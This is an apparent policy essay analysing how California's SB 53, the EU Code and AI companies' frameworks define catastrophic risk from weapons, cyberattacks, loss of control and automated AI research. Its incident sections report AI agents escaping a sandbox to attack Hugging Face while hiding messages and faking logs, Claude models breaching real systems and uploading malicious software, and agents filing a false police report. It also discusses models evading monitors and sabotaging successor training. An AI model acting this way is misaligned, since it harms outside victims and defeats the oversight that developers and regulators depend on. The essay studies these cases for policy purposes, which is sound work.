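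The trial also suggests that expert-level assistance may not enable a novice to do the work, a distinction that the legal and company wording can blur. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often can't recognize a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, whereas trained people can. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and supplies for one task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If Hong and colleagues are right, a model might give experts substantial help with known weapons before it gives novices much, which makes the absence of that combination from the companies' thresholds more important.

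The trial tested models from mid-2025, mainly Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the last weeks. The developers' usual filters for dangerous content were off. These models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about a model like Mythos 5.1. The paper warns against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since users will get better at working with models and the tools around them will improve. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or carry a single project from start to finish.

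Policymakers were reading the evidence differently when the trial began. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the final report of California's expert working group, which found that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks from novices had grown since March 2025. The trial doesn't refute this finding, but it is a reason to discount evidence that consists mainly of test scores.

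### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI notes that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Its safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats, and none of its three CBRN tiers mentions nuclear or radiological threats. It promises to keep researching threat models for both and to consult national security officials.

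This is a good explanation for the lack of detailed public tests, but not for the lack of a tier. A company could describe the level of help that would worry it and leave the testing to people with security clearances. SB 53 requires thresholds only for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI might argue that physical barriers make a model's help with nuclear weapons immaterial, though it hasn't said so. That argument would be harder to make under the Code, which requires tiers for CBRN without that condition. The AI Office would have to decide whether tiers for two of the four CBRN categories are enough.

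Google DeepMind's risk domain is named for all four types of weapon, but the framework sets no separate level for any of them. Its levels depend on uplift in "reference scenarios", which the framework doesn't describe. These may include a nuclear or radiological scenario, which would make the framework's coverage broader than OpenAI's, but readers can't check this.

Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer covers nuclear or radiological risks, but its compliance framework does. When Anthropic announced that framework, it mentioned a "tiered system" for evaluating models against its risk categories but did not describe the tiers. The September 2026 system card, which Anthropic says reports tests under both documents, has a section on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear or radiological ones.

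Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on Anthropic's tests of its models with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and national laboratories to tell worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, and Anthropic was already using it on conversations with Claude. The company's stated reason for the partnership resembles OpenAI's argument. Anthropic described nuclear risks as "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate because the information is so sensitive, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

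The government can help a company test for nuclear risks and build safeguards against them without the company publishing a threshold. Outsiders then have to trust that someone has set one. This may be unavoidable for nuclear weapons, because a precise public threshold could reveal something about which knowledge matters.

The case for treating radiological weapons the same way is much weaker. A "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, needs no fissile material and no secret design, so most of OpenAI's reasons don't apply to it. It might kill fewer than 50 people, but if it contaminated the centre of a large city, the damage to property could plausibly exceed $1 billion. That would be enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, and a model that gave expert-level help with such a bomb could still be below every CBRN threshold OpenAI has published.

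## Cyberattacks

California's definition and the companies' documents differ more on cyberattacks than on weapons. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, while the Code and the companies' cyber categories mostly concern models that help human attackers. A model could therefore greatly increase a criminal gang's ability to carry out cyberattacks without posing a catastrophic risk under California law.

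### Why human-directed attacks fall outside item (B)

In item (B) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the condition "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" precedes both cyberattacks and the four listed crimes, so it applies to both. If the Legislature had wanted the condition to apply only to the four crimes, it would naturally have put it after the word "cyberattack". The law firm Goodwin (2025) also applies the condition to both in its summary of the law.

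Any meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision puts the attack outside (B).

The rest of the list supports this reading. Item (A) covers "providing" expert-level assistance with a weapon, whereas (B) covers only "engaging in" conduct. The July draft also covered assisting in a cyberattack, but the Legislature removed those words in September 2025. Courts tend to treat such deletions as deliberate.

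### A directed attack that costs $1.5 billion

Suppose five criminals use a frontier model to attack a company that runs refrigerated warehouses. The model explains how to get into the company's systems, writes the software and suggests what to do next. One of the criminals reads each suggestion and decides whether to follow it. The attack wrecks the cooling equipment, spoils the stock and destroys the company's records, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

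If the group couldn't have carried out the attack without the model, the model contributed materially. The loss came from a single incident and was 1.5 times California's threshold. But the risk of such an attack isn't a catastrophic risk under California's law, because a person supervised the model throughout, and it neither helped with a CBRN weapon nor evaded anyone's control. Under the Code, the same attack seems to be a clear case of cyber offence, unless someone argues that it wasn't "sophisticated".

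The type of loss matters too. If $600 million of the total were sales the company lost while it was closed, the property damage might come to only $900 million, and the attack would fail California's harm test as well.

The legal result changes with how closely the criminals watch the model:

| How the group uses the model | Is there meaningful human oversight? | Within (B)? |
|---|---|---|
| A member approves every step | yes | no |
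| A member picks the target and checks progress once a day | unclear | unclear |
| A member picks the target and leaves the model alone until it has finished | probably not | probably |
| The group directs the attack but leaves the model alone for the stage that does most of the damage | not during that stage | arguably |

The same damage can thus be inside or outside the definition depending on whether a criminal went to bed.

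### Other readings of the statute

A lawyer could argue that the definition covers the directed attack by starting with the word "meaningful", which the statute doesn't define. Oversight usually suggests a check by someone who would stop the harm. On this reading, a criminal who directs the attack isn't providing meaningful oversight, and (B) would cover nearly all criminal use. But (B) refers to "human" oversight without specifying whose, while (C) specifies the control of the "developer or user". "Intervention" is also a neutral word, since a criminal who corrects the model's mistakes has intervened.

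The last row of the table supports a better argument. The harm must arise from an incident "involving" a model that does something on the list, but the sentence does not require the model to act alone throughout the incident. If the model breaks into the warehouse controls and destroys them overnight while the group is away, that stage is itself an unsupervised cyberattack. A court could accept this argument using the ordinary meaning of the words. The gap in California's definition would then shrink as attackers leave models to work alone for longer.

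Item (C), which covers a model evading its developer's control, is less likely to apply. The criminals may have tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, but they were the ones who got round the developer's rules, and the model did as they asked. If every such trick counted as evasion by the model, (C) would cover most misuse, and the condition in (B) would have almost no effect. Item (A) might apply to a few directed attacks, such as one that makes a chemical plant release toxic gas, if a court accepted that the group had turned the plant into a chemical weapon.

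Some evidence also suggests that lawmakers had human hackers in mind. The California Legislature stated in its findings that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave AI-enabled hacking as an example. The California Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned the use of models "to carry out cyberattacks at scale" in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office listed "major cyber-attacks" among the incidents that companies would have to report.

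This evidence is weaker than it looks. Findings can help interpret an unclear provision, but they can't restore words that the Legislature removed. The finding is also consistent with (B), because a criminal who sets a model to attack on its own is a malicious user. The press release from Wiener's office probably describes the draft that still covered assistance. It refers to "safety and security protocols", which lawmakers later replaced with "frontier AI frameworks" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

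A developer has to assess its model before knowing who will use it or how. If the model can carry out a whole attack alone, unsupervised use is foreseeable and the developer must consider it. A model that can only give advice does not raise the same risk of an unsupervised attack, even if its advice would be worth billions of dollars to a skilled gang. In practice, (B) works as a threshold of autonomy, which the companies' own thresholds only partly measure.

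### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's compliance framework has three tiers for cyber offence. They run from help for a human attacker to attacks that the model carries out itself:

| Threshold | What the model does | Who runs the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods | a person |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | substantially increases what small organizations can do, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | a person or the model |
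| OpenAI, Tier 3 | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out a novel attack from a high-level goal | the model |
| Google, critical level | adds expected harm at severe scale by assisting threat actors | a person |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | not described in the announcement, which names cyber offence and refers to tiers | not stated |

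The warehouse attack could happen with a model in OpenAI's lowest tier if the criminals used known methods. OpenAI gives "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as an example for Tier 1, and its phrase "material technical assistance" is close to the statute's "materially contribute". The framework's general definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to $1 billion of property damage, with no condition about human oversight. OpenAI therefore defines the risk more broadly than California does, but places some of the help that could cause it in the lowest tier.

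OpenAI also divided (B) between two categories. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, but omits autonomous cyberattacks, which the statute lists alongside those crimes. These attacks presumably belong under cyber offence, which OpenAI describes in terms of "enabling" attacks and helping malicious actors. A model that attacks a company without being asked does not fit that description well, although Tier 3 would cover its ability to do so.

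In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it launched the model. The group argued that SB 53 had made those commitments binding.

A similar dispute over human-directed attacks would raise a harder question. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing "catastrophic risks", so a company could argue that its promises about human-directed attacks aren't legally part of its framework, even if they appear in the same document. The state would reply that the company published the whole document as its framework and has to comply with all of it. The state's position seems better to me-

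 a company that presents a document as its legal framework can hardly disown part of it later.

Google treats cyber as a form of misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. Its cyber domain covers "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of an attack. The warehouse attack fits this description if Google considers $1.5 billion of damage severe. An attack that a model starts by itself would have to come under Google's separate misalignment category.

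The category a developer assigns to a risk affects the safeguards. When a model reaches a capability level for misuse, Google DeepMind requires an assessment of the remaining risk only before external deployment, "not internal deployment or further development". For automated AI research and misalignment, it also requires one before high-risk internal deployment. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers models during development, and the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in internal tests.

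### Why Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber row

The main table of thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no row for cyberattacks, although Anthropic names cyber offence in its compliance framework.

Anthropic's voluntary policy most likely has no separate category for cyberattacks because a $1 billion attack would cause far less harm than the global destabilization the policy addresses. For risks outside the policy, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and other research. The policy could still cover some cyberattacks indirectly. A misaligned system might use one to sabotage its developer, and the row on automated research covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

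This explains the choice but is a weaker justification for it. An attack that disabled a continent's payment systems or power supply could well destabilize global systems, so the omission depends on a judgement about likelihood that the policy doesn't set out. The choice does benefit the public in one way, because Anthropic's promises about cyber offence are in the document that SB 53 obliges it to follow.

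### The break-in at Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from attacking switched off. The models were not supposed to be able to reach the open internet, but AI agents running on them found a way and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Mission Local reported that METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that about 700 agents took part.

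The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is a cyberattack in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, nobody exercised meaningful oversight, and (B) applies. The escape from isolation probably meets (C) as well.

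The best independent evidence, from METR and its partner Redwood Research, doesn't resolve the question about oversight. The two organizations agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and they could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May.

Hugging Face found no effect on customer-facing models or data apart from the five customer datasets, Xinhua reported. The damage is far below California's thresholds, but a catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm, so a small incident can be good evidence of one. In its next assessment, OpenAI should examine what the same agents could have done in two and a half days inside a hospital network or a bank.

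Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't apply, since nobody was hurt and no catastrophe occurred. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out because METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

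The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this fourth kind of incident, and only where the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply, although KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that a search for information about a test put nobody's life in danger. A critic would answer that hundreds of agents had just shown they could hide an attack on a real company from the people responsible for them. Snow spoke before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports in late August, so he may not have had the evidence about the logs. But the office continued to defend its position, telling Mission Local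 that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident they have.

The state may still learn of the risk from the summaries on internal use that OpenAI must regularly send the same office. Those summaries are confidential, however, and depend on the company's own view of what is catastrophic.

Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Its requirements for yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down are a better basis for that claim than its harm thresholds, because they didn't depend on a disaster happening first. He can't have meant the thresholds, since even $500 million is far more than the known damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in 2025 that SB 53 included no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's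 suspicions; in this case, the victim discovered the attack.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two older laws, one on public nuisance and one on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither law requires 50 casualties, $1 billion of damage or a model acting without supervision.

Some of the allegations would nonetheless fit SB 53's rules on misleading statements and published frameworks. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to comply with "its own internal policies". Under SB 53, but not under the older laws, the state would have to prove that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or that the policies were part of the published framework.

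They also carry much smaller penalties. The state would need to prove 200 violations by both defendants to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. These penalties may matter less than the other remedies. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

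The case could still affect how companies read SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agrees, developers will find it harder to claim that a similar but more destructive attack isn't a "foreseeable" risk, though they could still dispute whether the risk is material.

### Anthropic's incidents

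Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

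All four probably meet the conduct test under (B), if nobody was supervising the models closely enough to notice that the targets were real. The models' apparent belief that they were in a simulation doesn't change this, because (B) covers cyberattacks whether or not the same act by a human would be a crime. That condition applies only to conduct such as theft or extortion, where an honest mistake might be a defence. The upload to the repository is a slightly less certain case than the break-ins, because SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", but spreading malicious software would normally count.

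Item (C) fits less well here than in OpenAI's case. The models had internet access because of Anthropic's own mistake, and they were carrying out the kind of task Anthropic had set them. They arguably exceeded their instructions, but "evading" control suggests more than that.

None of the four incidents is known to have caused harm close to California's thresholds. They also fail the reporting test more clearly than the Hugging Face break-in does, because the fourth kind of critical safety incident requires deception and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

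Other incidents don't clearly involve a cyberattack. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups filed against five AI developers, describes an AI agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. A false report isn't a cyberattack or any of the four listed crimes. Even if the report led to a fatal raid, it would meet California's conduct test only if the agent had evaded the control of its developer or user.

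## Loss of control and AI that automates AI research

The third item on California's list, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", only partly overlaps with the risk that the Code calls loss of control. The companies' documents add sabotage by a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) and AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. A company that has assessed one of these four risks hasn't necessarily assessed the others.

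### Four different ideas

Evading control is something a model does, and it implies that someone is trying to control the model at the time. The Code describes a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for whatever reason. Sabotage, in Anthropic's sense, means damaging work that people have trusted the model with, such as training its successor, and a model could do this without leaving its developer's servers. AI can automate research without any misbehaviour by the model.

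Four invented cases show the differences:

| Case | Evading control (SB 53) | Humans lose control (the Code) | Sabotage (Anthropic) | Research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to an outside server to escape a shutdown | yes | yes | not by itself | no |
| A grid operator can't switch off its model without causing a blackout | no | yes | no | no |
| A model hides a flaw in the code that trains its successor | arguable | arguable | yes | no |
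| A model does a research team's work as instructed, and AI progress doubles | no | no, though it may lead there | no | yes |

The third case is arguable under California's definition because the model has got past its developer's checks, but the developer can still turn it off. SB 53 treats deception and loss of control as separate kinds of reportable incident, which suggests that the Legislature saw a difference between them. The argument for counting this case as loss of control is that a developer has less control over a model than it believes if it doesn't know what the model is doing.

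SB 53 also uses two phrases. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "evading" control, but its list of reportable incidents, summarized in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), refers to "loss of control" that causes death or injury. If a model keeps running a machine because the stop button is broken, and the machine injures someone, the developer has probably lost control of the model even though the model didn't evade control. A developer that watches only for evasion could miss an incident it has to report.

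Once a model has evaded control, California's definition doesn't limit how the harm comes about. For example, an escaped model might copy itself so many times that it overloads a hospital network and 60 patients die. The incident would fall under (C) because it involves a model evading control, even though nobody was attacking the hospital and the model may have committed none of the listed crimes. In this respect (C) is the broadest item on the list, although an escape that harms nobody doesn't meet the definition.

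Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that loss of control appears in SB 53, the Code, company policies and a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, but that there is no "actionable, shared understanding" of what it means. Each company has interpreted it differently.

### OpenAI's single category

OpenAI put nearly everything under one heading, loss of control. The definition in its compliance framework starts with the Code's wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, then adds California's item (C) and the four crimes from item (B). The statute refers to evading "the control" of the developer or user, which OpenAI changed to "the controls". The plural arguably covers more, since a model could evade one monitoring tool while remaining under its developer's control.

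The crimes in OpenAI's definition of loss of control fit the category badly. If a criminal told a model to blackmail 1,000 people and left it to work, the definition would class this as loss of control, because the model's autonomous conduct would be extortion if a human did it. Yet the model would be obeying its user throughout, and the user could stop it at any time.

OpenAI's three tiers measure something else:

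- **Tier 1:** the model completes complex tasks at below expert level, and deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting.
- **Tier 2:** it does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert, and can reliably avoid detection, even by someone monitoring its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works).
- **Tier 3:** it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

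A model probably doesn't need to reach Tier 2 to blackmail people. OpenAI can therefore use the tiers to measure the danger of escape, but not the danger of autonomous crime, which it put in the same category.

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except for risks related to AI self-improvement. But none of the tier descriptions mentions self-improvement or AI research, so it is hard to tell which parts are firm. Tiers 2 and 3 also require stealth as well as skill, so a model that did AI research better than any human without hiding it would be too skilled for Tier 1 but wouldn't qualify for Tier 2 or 3.

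This is probably because OpenAI relies here on its Preparedness Framework, which has separate thresholds for self-improvement. Even so, the company left those thresholds out of the document it wrote for regulators, though it repeated the weapons thresholds almost word for word.

### Google's merger and Anthropic's split

Google DeepMind covers misalignment and machine-learning research in one section of its framework. It sets a lower, "tracked" level for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation, and two critical levels for the model's effect on AI research. It describes research ability as a "cross-cutting risk factor" that can lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or wider effects on society.

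As a result, Google has no critical level for misalignment alone. A bank might use a model that is extremely good at hiding what it is doing but mediocre at AI research to run a payment system. However much damage the model could do there, it would stay at the tracked level, which doesn't require a safety case. Google may expect stealth and research ability to improve together. That seems a reasonable guess about general-purpose models, but the framework contains no argument for it.

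For misuse, Google may take into account that a rival's public model offers the same dangerous help. Its list for research and misalignment omits this factor, which makes sense because a misaligned model at another company doesn't make Google's own any safer. The list instead includes the model's "propensities", or what it tends to do. At the tracked level, Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies required.

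The weakness of this rule is that a model that reaches the tracked level is good at getting around oversight, so it may also be good at behaving well during tests. Evidence of its good tendencies is therefore least reliable where Google needs it most. However, Google plans to reassess these models periodically and may monitor their chain of thought in high-risk internal uses.

Anthropic used to link loss of control with the automation of AI research, as Google does. Its policy required a written case about misalignment once a model crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold for research ability. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier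 models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

The current Responsible Scaling Policy has a separate threshold for sabotage. An AI system meets it if people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, if it has a "moderate" capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge, and if it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The threshold depends partly on how people use the model, so the same model could meet it inside Anthropic but not at a small accounting firm.

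Anthropic thinks the danger is currently greatest inside the major AI companies, where a model could manipulate its successor's training or the evidence about its safety. The threshold is based on what a system could do if it were directed toward sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently". This seems to include a model that a malicious employee has secretly trained to commit sabotage, even though the employee wouldn't consider it misaligned.

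Anthropic's compliance framework groups "AI sabotage and loss of control" together, according to Anthropic's announcement. This category is closer to the two laws than Google's arrangement because it covers both a model's covert actions and what happens when people can't stop it. But Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. If Gallagher is right, the document that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow omits its more detailed plans for preventing sabotage.

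### xAI, Meta and the others

xAI took a different approach and measured how often its models lie. Its framework of August 2025 set a limit for loss of control on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The model's dishonesty rate had to be below one in two, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported.

The limit has the advantage that outsiders can check it, which is more than they can do with a phrase like "moderate capacity for subterfuge". They found a problem almost at once. A week after publishing the limit, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant to a model designed for coding, and replies that loss of control may be a greater risk in a model that acts as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but only a dishonesty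 rate of 49% would be just within the limit.)

A lying score is also a rough proxy for the risks that either law describes. A weak model that lies constantly might be easy to switch off, while a capable model that lies in only 5% of its answers could be more dangerous, because it could choose to lie when it matters most.

Meta and xAI cover loss of control but not research automation, while Amazon does the opposite. The developers evidently don't agree that one of these subjects includes the other.

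### How much automation is too much?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all set thresholds for research automation in their voluntary policies, but at different points. OpenAI's thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | none |
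| OpenAI, Critical | the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or for several months produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | none |
| Google, acceleration | use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | none |
| Google, automation | the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | about the same as the team |
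| Anthropic, substitution | the models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers | within five times the cost |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress runs at double its previous pace, plausibly because of automated research | none |

If automation doubled the speed of AI progress while people still did some of the work in every team, this would probably meet Anthropic's and Google's acceleration thresholds. It wouldn't meet the speed test for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires progress five times as fast.

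Google's automation level is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean every team or at least one. On the second reading, Google would reach its top level long before Anthropic, which asks whether its models could replace the entire research staff. But Google's condition on cost makes its level harder to reach, since a model that did the work at four times the price would satisfy Anthropic's condition and not Google's.

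Anthropic defines doubling the pace as making two years' progress in one. In its example, AI companies triple the computing power they use each year, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a yearly gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that pace would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year, not 18.

This is a demanding test. If computing power kept growing threefold a year, methods would have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three years' worth of improvement in one year (3 × 3 × 3). If automated researchers only doubled the pace at which methods improve, to ninefold a year, the total gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9). Overall progress would then run at 1.5 times its old pace, and the company would still be below the threshold. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

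Anthropic must also compare the new pace with the fastest it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models, and then consider whether extra staff or computing power explains the change. The threshold allows it to act on expected as well as observed progress. Google's acceleration level, by contrast, requires that a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so a model can reach it only after the acceleration has begun.

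Google DeepMind can measure the risk from AI that automates AI research better than most other risks, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. With misuse, outsiders might put much more effort into misusing a model than Google DeepMind puts into testing it. For automated research, the company may therefore use records of its own progress as evidence, but outsiders can't easily see those records.

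### A risk or a source of risk?

The Code classifies the automation of AI research as a source of systemic risk and lists it as a possible origin of loss of control. The glossary, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, defines a source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written with both laws in mind, classifies research automation the same way.

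The classification matters because a signatory must set capability tiers for the four specified risks but not for sources of risk. It could meet the requirement for loss of control with tiers for stealth and autonomy, without stating how much research automation would concern it. OpenAI's compliance framework comes close to doing this, although it names self-improvement as a cause of loss of control.

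Treating automation only as a source of loss of control also omits one of the developers' main worries, which is that it could concentrate power. If obedient AI researchers put one company years ahead of everyone else, humans would still be in control, but only very few of them. Anthropic has this in mind when it refers to "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The Code includes concentration of power among its examples of further risks, but each signatory largely decides for itself whether to treat it as systemic.

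California's list doesn't mention research automation, and a model that does research as instructed isn't evading anyone's control. The law may still cover research automation indirectly. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) covers the risk that a developer's use of "a frontier model" will contribute to an incident involving "a frontier model" that does something on the list, without specifying that both are the same model. If a company uses one model to build a second, and the second escapes and kills 100 people, the company's use of the first arguably contributed to the deaths.

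A developer would reply that this chain of events is too long for the risk to be foreseeable. That reply is weaker if the company has published a threshold for the danger. But the argument for counting the risk under the legal definition works only where a later model causes a disaster of the kind the definition lists, so it doesn't cover a shift in the balance of power.

California's required summaries cover catastrophic risks from models used inside the companies, which is mainly where research automation happens. OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight, so it wouldn't cover a model that does AI research as instructed.

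### Two proposals for federal law

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed US federal rules that would name research automation. Anthropic (2026) listed four risks in its *Advanced AI Framework*: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Developers would have to test their models for each risk and publish the results. At least every six months, they would report how much risk remained in each category after safeguards.

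Anthropic describes the fourth category as research in key domains that could "accelerate or amplify" the first three risks. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the proposal, describes it the same way. By this description, automation is still a source of risk, but developers would have to assess it as if it were a risk itself. The proposal also keeps a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, so it leaves out the balance of power, which Anthropic's voluntary policy gives as a reason for the threshold.

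OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that companies evaluate their models for cyber and CBRN risks, loss of control, misalignment, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI accelerating the development of AI. OpenAI sees early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems and calls it potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. The company wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors would check them periodically.

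OpenAI published this on 2 June, five days after the compliance framework that puts self-improvement inside loss of control. The two documents probably differ because the framework covers what existing laws require, and OpenAI thinks the laws should require something else. OpenAI is unlikely to have learned much about the risk in five days. Anthropic also seems to think that the laws should require something else.

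The proposals are weaker evidence of what the companies would do without a law. Either company could have made research automation a separate category in its compliance framework without action from Congress. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks, so it has an interest in making its proposal look more thorough than California's law. Its blueprint mainly proposes measurement and doesn't name a level of self-improvement at which a developer would have to stop.

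### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and the Midas Project complained that the company hadn't applied the safeguards that the model's High cybersecurity rating required. These safeguards were aimed at the model itself rather than at hackers, and were meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

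It makes sense to link the two subjects because a model that can break into a well-defended company may also be able to escape its developer's monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents came close to this danger when they escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a High cyber rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

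OpenAI's reading is sensible as policy, since a model that can write an exploit but loses track of its plan after an hour is a limited threat to its developer. The dispute was about whether the framework contained that condition. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Gallagher also points out that OpenAI says in the safety report's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but later acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

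The Midas Project made a second argument that would matter even if OpenAI's reading were correct. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, so the company couldn't show that the new one lacked the ability. OpenAI has elsewhere treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. Here it was confident enough in its indirect tests to treat the model as below the threshold.

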